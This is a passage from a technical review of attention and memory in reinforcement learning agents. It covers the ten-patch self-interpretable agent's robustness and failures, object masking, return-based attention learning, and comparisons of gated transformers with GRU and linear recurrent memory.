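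Pan and colleagues value human-like scanpaths because people can follow them more easily. That makes a path plausible, which Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish from faithful. A hard-attention model's path records which patches the model selected, whether or not a person would have selected them. Controlling the spread of the random draws raised EVA's human-likeness from 0.032 to 0.064 without changing the reward for looking, so a more human-like scanpath does not show that the model looks for more human reasons.

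### A cue that monkeys and networks both use

Laboratory tasks allow a closer comparison because researchers control where it is best to attend. Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025), in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, trained a network on a standard test of attention in monkeys and people. A cue first marks one position on the screen. After a blank frame, four striped patches appear, and in half of the trials one of them later changes orientation. The agent receives a reward of 1 for correctly reporting a change, or for waiting until the end when there is none. The cue's appearance indicates how reliable it is, from 25%, which is chance level with four positions, to 100%.

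The network keeps a separate memory for each of the four positions, which helps determine its soft attention to the next frame. After training on reward alone, it detected about 50% of 10-degree changes at the cued position when the cue was completely reliable, but only about 15% of such changes at an uncued position. When the cue was only 25% reliable, the difference mostly disappeared. The network attended strongly to the cue and kept its attention there through the blank frame. It spread its attention out when the patches appeared, then shifted it back to the cued position just before a change was due. Studies of monkeys and people have found similar patterns.

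Part of this similarity could come from the task. If the cue is always right, any apparent change elsewhere must be noise, so both monkeys and networks earn more reward by ignoring it. That incentive alone does not seem to be enough, though. When Morgan and colleagues trained the same architecture on correct answers instead of reward, it performed reasonably well but detected changes regardless of the cue. They conclude that both reward and the way memory alters attention are critical, but they mostly compare the variants using labels such as "strong" and "weak" instead of numbers.

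They also intervened on the attention weights. Raising the weight of one position at the moment of the change altered how often the network detected the change, but raising it when the cue appeared had little effect. In monkeys, the effect of electrically stimulating an area that controls attention depends on timing in a similar way. The intervention on the weights shows that attention affects the network's decisions, which gaze similarity alone cannot establish. It is less certain whether the network and the monkey use attention in the same way, because the comparison is qualitative and covers a single task.

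### Exploring one dimension at a time

Researchers can also build a human strategy into an algorithm. Zhu, An and Ji (2026), in *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions*, start from an experiment in which people arranged foods to suit a customer with unknown preferences. Only two of the foods' dimensions affected the reward. Participants tended to pick one dimension, try several combinations within it and then move on to the next. Those who did this more often were more likely to earn a full score.

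Their algorithm, TDGE, applies this strategy to recommending films, music and beauty products. It groups descriptive tags into dimensions by meaning. For each recommendation, it selects promising dimensions, then tags within them, and then one item with those tags. It uses the reward to update its estimates at all three levels, so feedback on one film also informs its estimates for other films that share the relevant tags. This resembles the learning that Leong and colleagues observed, where feedback mostly changed the values of attended features. Unlike a move in a game, however, a recommendation does not change the environment.

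Zhu and colleagues measured regret, the total reward lost by not always recommending the best item. Over 10,000 film recommendations, TDGE lowered regret from 2,300 to 1,573 with a linear model of the user's preferences and from 2,418 to 1,669 with a neural model. On the music and beauty products, TDGE lowered regret by 4.5% to 12% with neural models but made no significant difference with the linear model.

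TDGE often recommended two to five films in a row from the same dimension, whereas the ordinary neural algorithm usually switched after one. The resemblance to people is unsurprising because the algorithm chooses a dimension before it chooses a film. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that it works as the human mind does. The choice of dimensions mattered more than having a hierarchy. When Zhu and colleagues grouped films instead of tags, regret fell by only 5% to 9%, compared with about 30% when they grouped tags.

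## Agents that act on ten patches of the screen

Soft attention passes a blend of the whole frame to later layers, so an agent whose attention map highlights only a few areas may still use information from anywhere on the screen. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), Tang, Nguyen and Ha built an agent that selects ten small patches of each frame and gives only their positions to the network that chooses the action. They wanted people to be able to see on the screen which patches the agent had chosen, and they expected an agent that ignores most of the frame to cope better when irrelevant parts of it change.

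### From 529 patches to 20 numbers

The agent shrinks each colour frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts out overlapping square patches 7 pixels wide, starting a new one every 4 pixels in each direction. This gives 23 × 23 = 529 patches, each with 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 colour values.

The next step is self-attention, in which every part of the input supplies both a query and a key. One small layer turns each patch into a query of 4 numbers, and another turns it into a key of 4 numbers. The network multiplies every key by every query, divides the results by √147, and applies a softmax to each row of the resulting 529-by-529 table. Tang and colleagues interpret a row as a vote. Each patch has one vote, which it divides among all the patches, including itself. The sum of a column is the number of votes one patch receives. Here is an example with three patches:

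| Votes from | For the road edge | For the grass | For the tarmac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Grass | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tarmac | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the agent could keep only one of these patches, it would keep the road edge. The real agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes and looks up the coordinates of their centres. The controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives only these 20 numbers from a frame of 27,648 values.

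The agent therefore discards the contents of the winning patches too, so the controller receives coordinates with no indication of whether they mark a fireball or a wall. It can still act sensibly because it trains together with the selection. If the selection consistently picks the same kinds of things, the controller can learn what the coordinates usually mark.

The agent has 3,667 parameters, with 592 in each of the query and key layers and 2,483 in the controller. Tang and colleagues compare it with a world-model agent from 2018, which compresses each frame with a network trained to reconstruct the image. That agent has 4,733,485 parameters, about 1,300 times as many. Their PPO baseline has 445,955, about 120 times as many.

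### Training by evolution

Keeping only the top ten patches is a form of hard attention, so it provides no usable gradient for backpropagation. The hard-attention version of DARQN got around this by sampling locations and learning with REINFORCE. Tang and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients.

Their method, CMA-ES, draws 256 candidate sets of parameters from a normal distribution and runs the agent with each one. It then shifts the distribution towards the candidates that scored best, learns which parameters should change together, and draws again. On the driving task, a candidate's score is its average over 16 episodes.

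CMA-ES tracks how parameters vary together in a table with one entry for every pair. The table has about 13 million entries for the ten-patch agent's 3,667 parameters but would have 22 trillion for the world-model agent, so the method is practical only because the ten-patch agent is so small. Evolution also uses only the total reward of an episode, so it does not have to work out which look led to the reward. But it needs many episodes. On the driving task, one generation takes 256 × 16 = 4,096 episodes, and 1,000 generations take about 4 million.

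### Which differences in score are real

In CarRacing, the agent steers a car around a randomly generated track, seen from above. It earns 1,000 points for covering the whole track and loses 0.1 per step, so a full lap in 860 steps scores 914. In DoomTakeCover, the agent dodges fireballs in a room and earns one point for each step it survives, up to 2,100. CarRacing counts as solved at an average score above 900, and DoomTakeCover at an average above 750. The table shows averages and standard deviations over 100 episodes.

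| Agent | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch agent | 914 ± 15 | 1,125 ± 589 |
| World-model agent | 906 ± 21 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| Same network as the world model, trained by a genetic algorithm | 903 ± 73 | not reported |
| Genetic algorithm that also protects new variants | not reported | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | not reported |

On DoomTakeCover, the lead of 33 points over the world-model agent is much smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 81. On CarRacing, the lead of 8 points over the same agent is about three standard errors, so the choice of test tracks probably doesn't explain it, but the lead of 11 points over the genetic algorithm is only about 1.5 standard errors.

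A much larger test found a smaller lead for the ten-patch agent on CarRacing. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, ran about 2 million episodes and measured 903 ± 49 for the ten-patch agent and 899 ± 46 for the world-model agent. With so many episodes, the 4-point gap is not chance, but it amounts to only 40 steps per lap. The ten-patch agent was also more likely to fail badly. It scored 150 or less about 25 times per million episodes, compared with about 9.5 times for the world-model agent, although both rates are based on a few dozen failures at most.

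The small agent matches much larger networks on these two tasks using 20 numbers per frame. The argument that attention is an improvement depends on how the agent performs when the scene changes.

### Changing the scene without retraining

Tang and colleagues tested the trained agents on altered versions of the games without further training. In CarRacing, they shifted the colours of the road and grass by random amounts, added black bars at both sides of the screen, or placed a red blob near the car.

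| Agent | Original | Changed colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch agent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World-model agent | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

The ten-patch agent kept at least 94% of its score in each of these tests, while the world-model agent lost more than 80% of its score when the side bars were added. These gaps are far larger than the noise. Tang and colleagues attribute the world-model agent's drop in score to its training objective. They argue that a network trained to reconstruct the whole image also encodes details that don't matter for driving, and that changing those details disrupts the controller. However, the blob barely affected PPO or the genetic algorithm, neither of which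 uses attention.

In DoomTakeCover, they raised the walls, changed the texture of the floor, or hung a sign with text in the air.

| Agent | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Hovering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch agent | 1,125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1,120 ± 613 | 1,035 ± 627 |
| World-model agent | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |

The world-model agent lost about three quarters of its score each time. For the ten-patch agent, only the drop with higher walls exceeds two standard errors, so the other two drops could be due to chance.

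Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit an attention-based agent. Apart from the shift in the road's colour, the changes did not affect the road, the monsters or the fireballs. They expect that the agent might have done as badly as the other agents, or worse, if they had altered other properties of the things it attends to.

### Backgrounds that win the vote

Other changes made the agent fail. When Tang and colleagues drew a second, fake lane beside the real one, the agent attended to it, crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with a video of a cat, the car stopped while the agent attended to the cat's white belly. With random noise as the background, all the selected patches were on the noise, and the score fell to −58 ± 12, which corresponds to covering about 4% of the track.

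This weakness probably came from evolving the agent in the original game. Patches with almost no votes were mostly featureless, such as open grass, while the selected patches contained road edges or the red and white markers at turns. A preference for patches with visible structure is enough to find the road against a plain background, but noise has visible structure everywhere. The voting step also receives no information about where a patch is, so it could not have evolved to favour particular parts of the screen.

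Training from scratch on the noisy background raised the score to 577 ± 243, but the selected patches still never lay on the road. According to the web version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, the controller seems to have learned to avoid the selected places. Tang and Ha explain in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) that it appears to estimate where the lane is from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen. This would also explain why the agent drove worse with fewer patches, scoring 452 with 5 and 660 with 20, since more patches outline the road more clearly.

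The agent gets around most of the track, although anyone looking at a picture of these patches would conclude that it had failed to find the road.

*Towards self-attention based visual navigation in the real world* (2022) applies the same design to 3D navigation and reports that agents using fewer patches scored higher in training but generalised less well to new environments.

### What the bottleneck guarantees

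The controller has no direct access to the pixels of a discarded patch. If a change to the scene leaves the same ten patches in the same order, the controller receives the same 20 numbers and, given the same memory, takes the same action. This is not guaranteed for Mott and colleagues' query-driven agent, because its vision core mixes information between parts of the screen before attention selects anything.

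But the guarantee holds only while the selection stays the same, and the voting step uses every patch. In the three-patch example above, suppose a cat replaces the grass and receives 0.8 of each patch's vote. The cat then wins with 2.4, and the road edge can receive at most 0.6, so the controller no longer gets the road edge's position even though the road hasn't changed. Tang and colleagues were inspired by inattentional blindness, in which people miss things in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere. Their agent ignores unselected patches in a similar way, but only after the vote.

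A discarded patch can also affect the action without displacing anything important, because the choice of patches can itself carry information. There are about 2^90 ordered ways to pick ten patches out of 529, so the selection can convey up to 90 bits per frame. That is a tiny fraction of the frame's roughly 221,000 bits, but more than enough to signal that a monster has appeared in a corner. The LSTM also remembers positions from earlier frames, so a patch that is discarded now may still matter if it was selected a moment ago.

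Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, tried to fix the failure on new backgrounds by adding another attention layer before the vote. Identical small networks each process one 6-by-6-pixel patch over four frames, without receiving its position on the screen. The new layer combines their outputs into a grid of 1,024 codes, and the original method then selects ten of them. The table compares this agent with the original and with a version with a randomised input layer, using the paper's labels for the four new backgrounds.

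| Agent | Original | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch agent | 901 | −81 | −57 | −107 | −56 |
| With a randomised input layer | 885 | −51 | 709 | 656 | 122 |
| With the new attention layer | 801 | 646 | 503 | 661 | 171 |

The new layer recovered much of the score on three of the four backgrounds but lowered the score on the original game by 100 points. The agent could also drive when the patches arrived in a shuffled order. Tang and Ha suspect that the layer learns to remove irrelevant information before the vote. But the layer also weakens the guarantee, because each code can combine information from every patch on the screen, so the ten selected codes no longer correspond to ten places.

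### One region instead of ten patches

Square patches don't follow the boundaries of objects. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) replaced them with connected regions of similar colour. The agent reduces each frame to at most eight colours, finds the connected regions and describes each one with 11 numbers, such as its colour, position and size. Self-attention then selects one region, and the controller receives only the coordinates of its centre.

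A frame contains about 13 such regions in CarRacing and 11 in DoomTakeCover, compared with 529 patches. The agent has 1,406 parameters, 62% fewer than the ten-patch agent. Pinto and Tavares retrained the ten-patch agent for comparison, with half the population, generations and episodes per candidate. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over 400 episodes.

| Task | Ten patches | One region | Ten regions |
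|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | 889 ± 6 | 910 ± 1 | not reported |
| DoomTakeCover | 959 ± 59 | 931 ± 57 | 1,193 ± 75 |
| Training time, CarRacing | 97 hours | 36.5 hours | not reported |

The advantage on CarRacing is clear with this reduced number of training episodes, but the original ten-patch agent reached 914 with about eight times as many. On DoomTakeCover, one region did about as well as ten patches, and ten regions did better. The ten-region agent also had a larger attention layer and larger filters, so the number of regions isn't the only difference.

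The single region the agent selected is more revealing than the scores. In CarRacing, the agent selected the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction the car has to turn, so it could steer by the grass without needing the position of the road. In DoomTakeCover, it ignored the fireballs, selected the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side. The monsters aim at the agent's current position, so constant movement is enough to avoid many of their shots.

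The ten-patch agent scored about the same, and its patches lie on fireballs, but Pinto and Tavares suggest that its controller might also rely on regular movement and ignore the fireballs' coordinates. If so, its robustness in DoomTakeCover would have little to do with good attention, since an agent that hardly uses the screen would tolerate a new floor anyway. However, Tang and colleagues report that the agent changes its dodging near a wall instead of getting stuck, so it seems to use at least some of the positions. Neither study tested this directly by holding the fireballs' coordinates constant while the agent plays.

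Pinto and Tavares also did not test their agent on altered scenes. Its regions depend on colour, and early in training the dark track merged with the display at the bottom of the screen. Changing the colours could plausibly cause the same problem in a trained agent.

### When ignoring the background helps

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing irrelevant input makes agents more robust, without having the agent learn what to remove. They used an object detector to blank out everything on an Atari screen except the objects, then trained ordinary PPO agents on the result. On six games, these agents did as well as or better than agents that saw the full screen, and their performance dropped less when the colours changed.

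In Pong, agents often learn to follow the opponent's paddle, a known shortcut that works because the paddle normally moves with the ball. Blüml and colleagues tested this by changing the game so that the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent trained on the full screen dropped from a perfect score of 21 to −4.4, while one trained on the masked screen still scored 20. The mask leaves the misleading paddle visible, and Blüml and colleagues think it helped by making the ball easier to use.

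Masking failed in another test, on Riverraid, a game in which the player flies along a river that the mask removes. Removing the river made no difference in the normal game, where masked agents scored around 8,000 and the full-screen agent 7,849. When the researchers straightened the river, the full-screen agent still scored 6,689, but the masked agents fell below 3,000. Information that is irrelevant in training can become relevant later, and an agent that never received it cannot adjust. Changes to a game's rules also hurt masked agents in general, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports the same pattern for several kinds of object-based input.

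Learned attention can show a similar trade-off. *TaskSense* (2026) adds attention over an 8-by-8 grid to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment. The average score fell from 777 to 708 on one set of control tasks and rose from 397 to 490 on another. The published table seems to list the standard tasks first and the tasks with visual distractions second. If so, attention helped only on the tasks with distractions. On a task with a running cheetah, attention settled on the animal's legs when the agent also had to learn to infer its own actions from the observations, and was diffuse otherwise.

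### Learning where to look from differences in return

The extra objective in *TaskSense* gives attention its own training signal, as does the robot manipulation method in *Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025). The latter method assumes that if two views look alike but lead to different returns, whatever distinguishes them is probably relevant to the task.

The agent's convolutional network processes the whole camera image. A small module then predicts five numbers that define a single oval area of attention: the two coordinates of its centre, its width, its height and its tilt. The agent applies soft attention by multiplying the features at each location by a weight that is highest at the centre of the oval and falls off smoothly.

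During training, the agent stores up to 100,000 earlier views with the returns that followed. It picks one view as an anchor, finds the 16 most similar views, and takes one with a higher return and one with a lower return. The training rule then lowers the loss

max(0, D(anchor, higher) − D(anchor, lower) + α)

where D measures how different two views are after attention has weighted them, and α is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the differences are 0.30 and 0.32. The loss is 0.08, so attention should shift. If it moves to the gap between the gripper and the object, and the differences become 0.15 and 0.40, the loss is zero. This loss trains only the attention module and leaves the convolutional network alone.

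Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks such as pushing and lifting objects, with three training runs each. They measured how many steps of experience an agent needed to succeed half the time. The oval alone, trained only on the usual reward, beat an agent without attention on five of six tasks. It also beat a version that could weight every location freely. On one task, that version did worse than the agent without attention. The return-based signal added little on easy tasks. The agent without attention needed 2.52 times as much experience as the full method on PokeCube, and about 1.9 times as much on PushT. On a task that involved lifting a peg upright, only the full method reached 50% success.

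The return-based signal mattered most when Lee and colleagues added distracting objects to PushT. Without the signal, agents using the oval did worse than agents with no attention, while the full method solved the task. The agents trained with these objects present, so the result shows that attention can learn to ignore distractions seen in training. Lee and colleagues did not test unfamiliar scenes in this experiment, but Tang and colleagues did in theirs.

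The method also slows each training step. On PushT, it processed a third fewer steps per second but reached 50% success in 80% of the time the baseline took. Using the signal only every second or fourth update saved some computation, but training was still about 15% slower than the baseline overall.

The signal is sometimes unreliable, because two similar views can lead to different returns when the agent later chooses different actions, and then nothing in the images explains the gap. Many comparisons should average some of this out. Lee and colleagues note that when rewards are rare, most views have the same return, so comparing them gives no signal. A single oval also cannot cover two distant places, as a robot with two arms would need.

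## Attention over remembered observations

The agents described so far mostly apply attention to the current frame and rely on an LSTM to remember earlier ones. An agent can also attend to earlier steps by storing a vector for each one and weighting these vectors whenever it acts.

### What a fixed-size memory loses

An LSTM rewrites its hidden state at every step, and so does the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar network with fewer gates. An observation from 500 steps ago can affect the current action only if it survived 500 rewrites. If the network keeps 99% of a stored number at each step, 37% remains after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. The gates can keep more than 99%, but the network has to learn to do so from a learning signal that travels back through the same 500 steps. The survey *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2023) lists this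 forgetting among the problems that led researchers to try transformers.

A transformer is a stack of self-attention layers, the same mechanism the ten-patch agent uses to score patches against one another. Here the attention is over time steps instead of patches. The current step supplies the query, and every stored step supplies a key and a value. Position codes indicate when each step happened.

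A stored observation does not fade, but it competes with all the others for attention weight. Suppose an agent needs one cue among 500 stored steps, and the other 499 have equal scores. The cue gets 90% of the weight if its score is 8.4 higher than theirs. With 1,500 stored steps, its score must be 9.5 higher. Tripling the delay therefore requires only a slightly larger lead, whereas a recurrent state that lost 1% of the cue per step would retain almost none of it after 1,500 steps. But storage and computation grow with every step the agent keeps.

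### Why the standard transformer did not learn

In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) tried Transformer-XL, a transformer designed for long texts, as an agent's memory. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in 3D worlds, the transformer's mean human-normalised score was 5%, barely better than random play, while an LSTM reached 99.3%.

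They traced the failure to the way each layer combines its parts. Let E be the layer's input, with one vector per step, and M the vectors stored from earlier steps. A standard layer computes

Y = Norm(E + Attention(M, E))

E′ = Norm(Y + MLP(Y))

MLP is a small network that processes each step separately. Norm is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a common range. A 12-layer transformer applies layer normalisation 24 times between the observation and the action, so the current observation always changes before it reaches the output.

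Parisotto and colleagues moved the normalisation to the input of each part:

Y = E + ReLU(Attention(Norm(M, E)))

E′ = Y + ReLU(MLP(Norm(Y)))

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. E now has a path through the whole stack without any transformations. If the attention and the small networks produce values near zero at the start of training, the output is close to the current observation's vector, so the agent starts out nearly memoryless.

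They hypothesize that this helps because many tasks require reactive skills before memory becomes useful. An agent that cannot yet steer through a maze rarely reaches the point where remembering the maze would earn a reward, so it gets little signal about what to remember.

The final design, the gated transformer, also replaces each addition with a gate:

g(x, y) = (1 − z)·x + z·h, with z = σ(W·y + U·x − b)

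Here x is the input that bypasses the attention or the small network, y is the output of that part, and h is a candidate that combines them. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and W and U are learned. The bias b sets how open the gate is at the start. If the learned weights begin near zero, b = 2 gives z ≈ 0.12, so 88% of the input passes each gate, compared with half when b = 0. A 4-layer agent has eight gates, so about 36% of the input would pass straight through all of them with b = 2, and 0.4% with b = 0.

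Parisotto and colleagues compared these two settings in a 4-layer agent on Memory Maze, where the agent finds an apple, is moved to a random place and must find the apple again. Over ten runs of each setting, the agents that started with b = 2 learned much faster. Since only the starting bias differed, this is the most direct evidence that a nearly memoryless start helps.

### DMLab-30 and Numpad

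The table gives final scores on DMLab-30. In the capped score, each level counts for at most 100%. MERLIN, an earlier agent, writes to and reads from a separate memory store.

| Agent | Mean score | Capped score | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 3 layers | 99.3% | 84.0% | 9.25 |
| Standard transformer | 5.0% | 5.0% | 28.6 |
| Normalisation moved | 107.0% | 87.4% | 28.6 |
| Gated transformer | 117.6% | 89.1% | 66.4 |
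| Gated transformer, half width | 111.5% | not reported | 22.4 |
| MERLIN | 115.2% | 89.4% | not reported |

Moving the normalisation accounts for nearly all of the recovery. The gates add about 11 points and make training more reliable. When Parisotto and colleagues trained each design on Memory Maze with 25 different settings, training diverged in 16% of the runs where only the normalisation was moved and in none of the runs with gates. Only the gated transformer reached human performance there within 2 billion steps, in 10 of its 25 runs.

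The comparison with MERLIN is loose because MERLIN trained for 100 billion steps, ten times as many as the others, with a different algorithm and an additional training objective. The comparison with the LSTM is better controlled because both agents used the same learning algorithm, but the gated transformer has seven times as many parameters. Even the half-width version has 2.4 times as many, and the tables include no larger LSTM, so size may explain part of the gated transformer's lead.

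Parisotto and colleagues also split the suite into 8 levels that depend on memory, such as returning to a goal in a maze, and 22 that are more reactive, such as laser tag. In their learning curves, the gated transformer is far ahead of the LSTM on the memory levels and slightly ahead on the reactive ones. Adding a large memory therefore did not harm the agent on levels where it had little use for one.

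Numpad allows a more controlled increase in difficulty. A robot rolls over a grid of pads and must press them in a hidden order. A correct press earns 1 point, and a wrong one clears its progress. The robot can repeat a finished sequence for more points until 500 steps have passed, so its score mostly reflects how well it remembers the order. Four pads have 24 possible orders, and a grid of 16 pads requires a sequence up to four times as long.

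The LSTM did badly on all three grid sizes, and worse as the grid grew from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4. The gated transformer solved the smaller grids, but its performance began to drop at 4 × 4. An LSTM trained for twice as long still did not catch up.

### Remembering and assigning credit

In Numpad, the robot has to remember which pads it pressed and learn which presses led to later reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) separates these abilities with two definitions. A task's memory length is the number of recent observations needed to predict the next reward and observation as well as the full history would. Its credit assignment length is the number of steps it takes for the best action's total reward to overtake that of every worse action.

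They then built two mazes that differ by one step. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts on a cue that shows whether the goal is up or down, walks along a corridor and chooses at the junction. It receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule and a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal. The agent has to remember the cue for the whole walk, but it receives the penalty for a wrong step in the corridor immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1. An agent without memory can only guess at the junction, and averages 0.5.

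In the Active T-Maze, the cue lies one step to the left of the start. Stepping left carries no penalty but helps only at the junction, so the credit assignment length is the length of the whole task. Looking at the cue is worth 0.5, as in the two-door example, and the agent has to learn this from a reward that comes hundreds of steps later.

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | Solved at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps | Below 0.5 from 250 steps |
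| Active T-Maze | Failed at 250 steps | Failed at 250 steps |

The transformer's memory was clearly good enough for the Active T-Maze, and its scores show that it reached the junction, but it did not learn to fetch the cue. At lengths of around 100 steps, transformers assigned credit better than LSTMs, and a second layer helped. Four layers were no better than two, and transformers of every depth tested failed to solve the long versions. The pattern was the same in Key-to-Door, where the agent has to pick up a key early to open a door at the end.

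The record of 1,500 steps also depends on how simple the Passive T-Maze is. In a version with images, the agent sees a colour, collects apples and then must choose the door of that colour. Beyond 120 steps, transformers did slightly better than LSTMs, but both chose the right door only about a third of the time, close to the rate of an agent without memory. Each apple gives an immediate reward, and apples make up more of the total reward in longer tasks, which weakens the incentive to learn the colour. On simulated robots with hidden velocities or positions, where remembering a few recent steps is enough, transformers needed more experience than LSTMs on most tasks.

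### Transformers against newer recurrent memories

Later comparisons have not consistently favoured transformers. Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Gym*, tested a GRU and a Transformer-XL on three fixed-length tasks and on endless versions that get harder as long as the agent succeeds. In one endless version, the agent has to carry out a list of commands that grows by one each round.

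On the fixed tasks, the transformer completed 99% on average, but only if it also learned to reconstruct the current image. Without that objective it completed 56%, and the GRU completed 83%. On the endless tasks, the GRU did far better.

| Endless task | GRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Commands carried out | 115 | 17 |
| Tiles of an invisible path | 26 | 20 |
| Coins collected in the dark | 23.9 | 6.7 |

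The GRU's 115 is its best average during training. Pleines and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in the command task. Larger transformers did not close it. Training the transformer to predict the true position of its next target, supplied by the environment, raised its average from 16 commands to 36, and combining this with other changes raised it to 47. The network could therefore remember more than it had learned to from reward alone, which fits what Ni and colleagues found. The gates that Parisotto and colleagues introduced gave equal or lower scores here and required more computation, although Pleines and colleagues did not tune that version extensively.

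In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), which studies agents that must handle new tasks without further training, replacing the GRU with a transformer lowered performance in every case. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that transformers have had less impact in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and attributes this to their lack of recurrence and to computation that grows with the square of the sequence length.

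Recurrent networks have also improved. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) multiplies each stored number by a decay factor and adds the new input, with no gates. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) showed agents a single bit and asked for it after a delay. The LRU always recalled the bit after 512 steps, while a GRU did so for delays of up to 128 steps.

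More surprisingly, an LRU with random weights that stayed fixed during training managed 256 steps. Only the layers that process its output learned. Across 18 other memory tasks, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458. On simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, the frozen LRU kept 95% of the trained version's return. So for many of these tasks, an agent doesn't have to learn what to store if it learns to read its memory. Similarly, a transformer that stores everything only has to learn what to select when it uses its memory.

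*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of long operation. Its agent attends to a buffer of up to 32 of its most recent steps. When the buffer is full, the network compresses it and the previous summary into four new summary vectors, then clears the buffer. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained each agent on 500-step tasks and then ran it for 4,000 steps. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches the same dark room for a hidden key and door. In the other, it repeatedly runs the same maze with scrambled controls.

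| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors, 500-step task | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 steps | Maze goals, last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer and summary | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Transformer with full history | 24.6 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Last 40 steps only | 246 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

On runs as long as those in training, the full-history transformer, the GRU and the summary agent did about equally well in the dark room. The transformer had the highest accuracy, 99.8%, on questions about cards that had appeared long before. But after 4,000 steps it had almost stopped reaching goals in the maze. Erasing its history before each attempt did not prevent the decline, so an excess of old records is not the whole cause. The agents never trained on sequences longer than 500 steps, so the experiment tests how well each memory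 works beyond its training length. A transformer trained on longer runs might do better, but if it acted ten times a second it would still have to store about 5 GB of vectors per day.

Scores alone can hide why one memory beats another. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built each of their games in two versions, one that shows everything and one that hides part of the state. Two recurrent memories had nearly identical scores on the partly hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471. The lower-scoring one was better at remembering, since hiding information reduced its score by 0.090 less than it reduced the other's. But it was harder to train, since on the fully visible games it lowered scores, relative to an agent without memory, by 0.091 more than the other did.

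### What weights over past steps show

Attention weights over time are easier to label than weights over a screen, because each belongs to a particular moment. Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, trained an agent with self-attention over its last 32 steps in a maze where it must walk a figure of eight to make rewards appear on alternate sides. All four attention heads highlighted the step at which the agent first saw the most recent reward, and two also highlighted the steps when it walked through the central corridor. It makes sense to attend to these moments, since the side of the last reward determines where to go next.

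The labels become less exact in deeper networks. In the upper layers of a transformer, the vector stored for one step already contains information from earlier steps, just as a cell in Mott and colleagues' vision core can contain information from elsewhere on the screen. The gated transformer on DMLab-30 also has 12 layers with 8 heads each, so it computes 96 sets of attention weights for every decision.

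A strong influence from the past need not be useful either. Wang, He and colleagues measured how strongly each earlier frame affected the estimated return in their fully visible games. Although the current frame contained everything relevant, frames from the first two thirds of an episode considerably influenced the estimate in all seven memory designs they tested, including a transformer. As a result, adding noise to a single early frame could change an agent's choices much later.

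Intervening on the memory gives better evidence of its effect on behavior than a high attention weight, which can only suggest one. Wang, Xue and colleagues blocked their agent's attention to the summary but left the summary intact. In the dark room, performance fell to the level of an agent trained without a summary. They also replaced the summary with one from an agent in a different room. On its next attempt, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in that other room, so the summary's content directed its movements.

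Attention weights over remembered observations are evidence of how an agent uses an observation it already has. An agent could solve short versions of both the Passive and Active T-Mazes and, at the junction, give nearly all its weight to the step at which it saw the cue, with identical weight patterns in the two mazes. It starts on the cue in the Passive T-Maze but has to turn left at the start to see it in the Active T-Maze. The weights at the junction don't show whether it turned left to see the cue or for some other reason.

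## Separate policies for looking and acting, from games to robots

In the Active T-Maze, agents failed to fetch the cue because the reward for it came hundreds of steps later. An agent that controls its own view constantly faces a similar problem. Some designs therefore use a separate policy for looking, and most of them add an immediate reward for a good look. The added rewards usually raise scores, but they also define in advance what a good look is, which limits what we can learn from where the agent looks.

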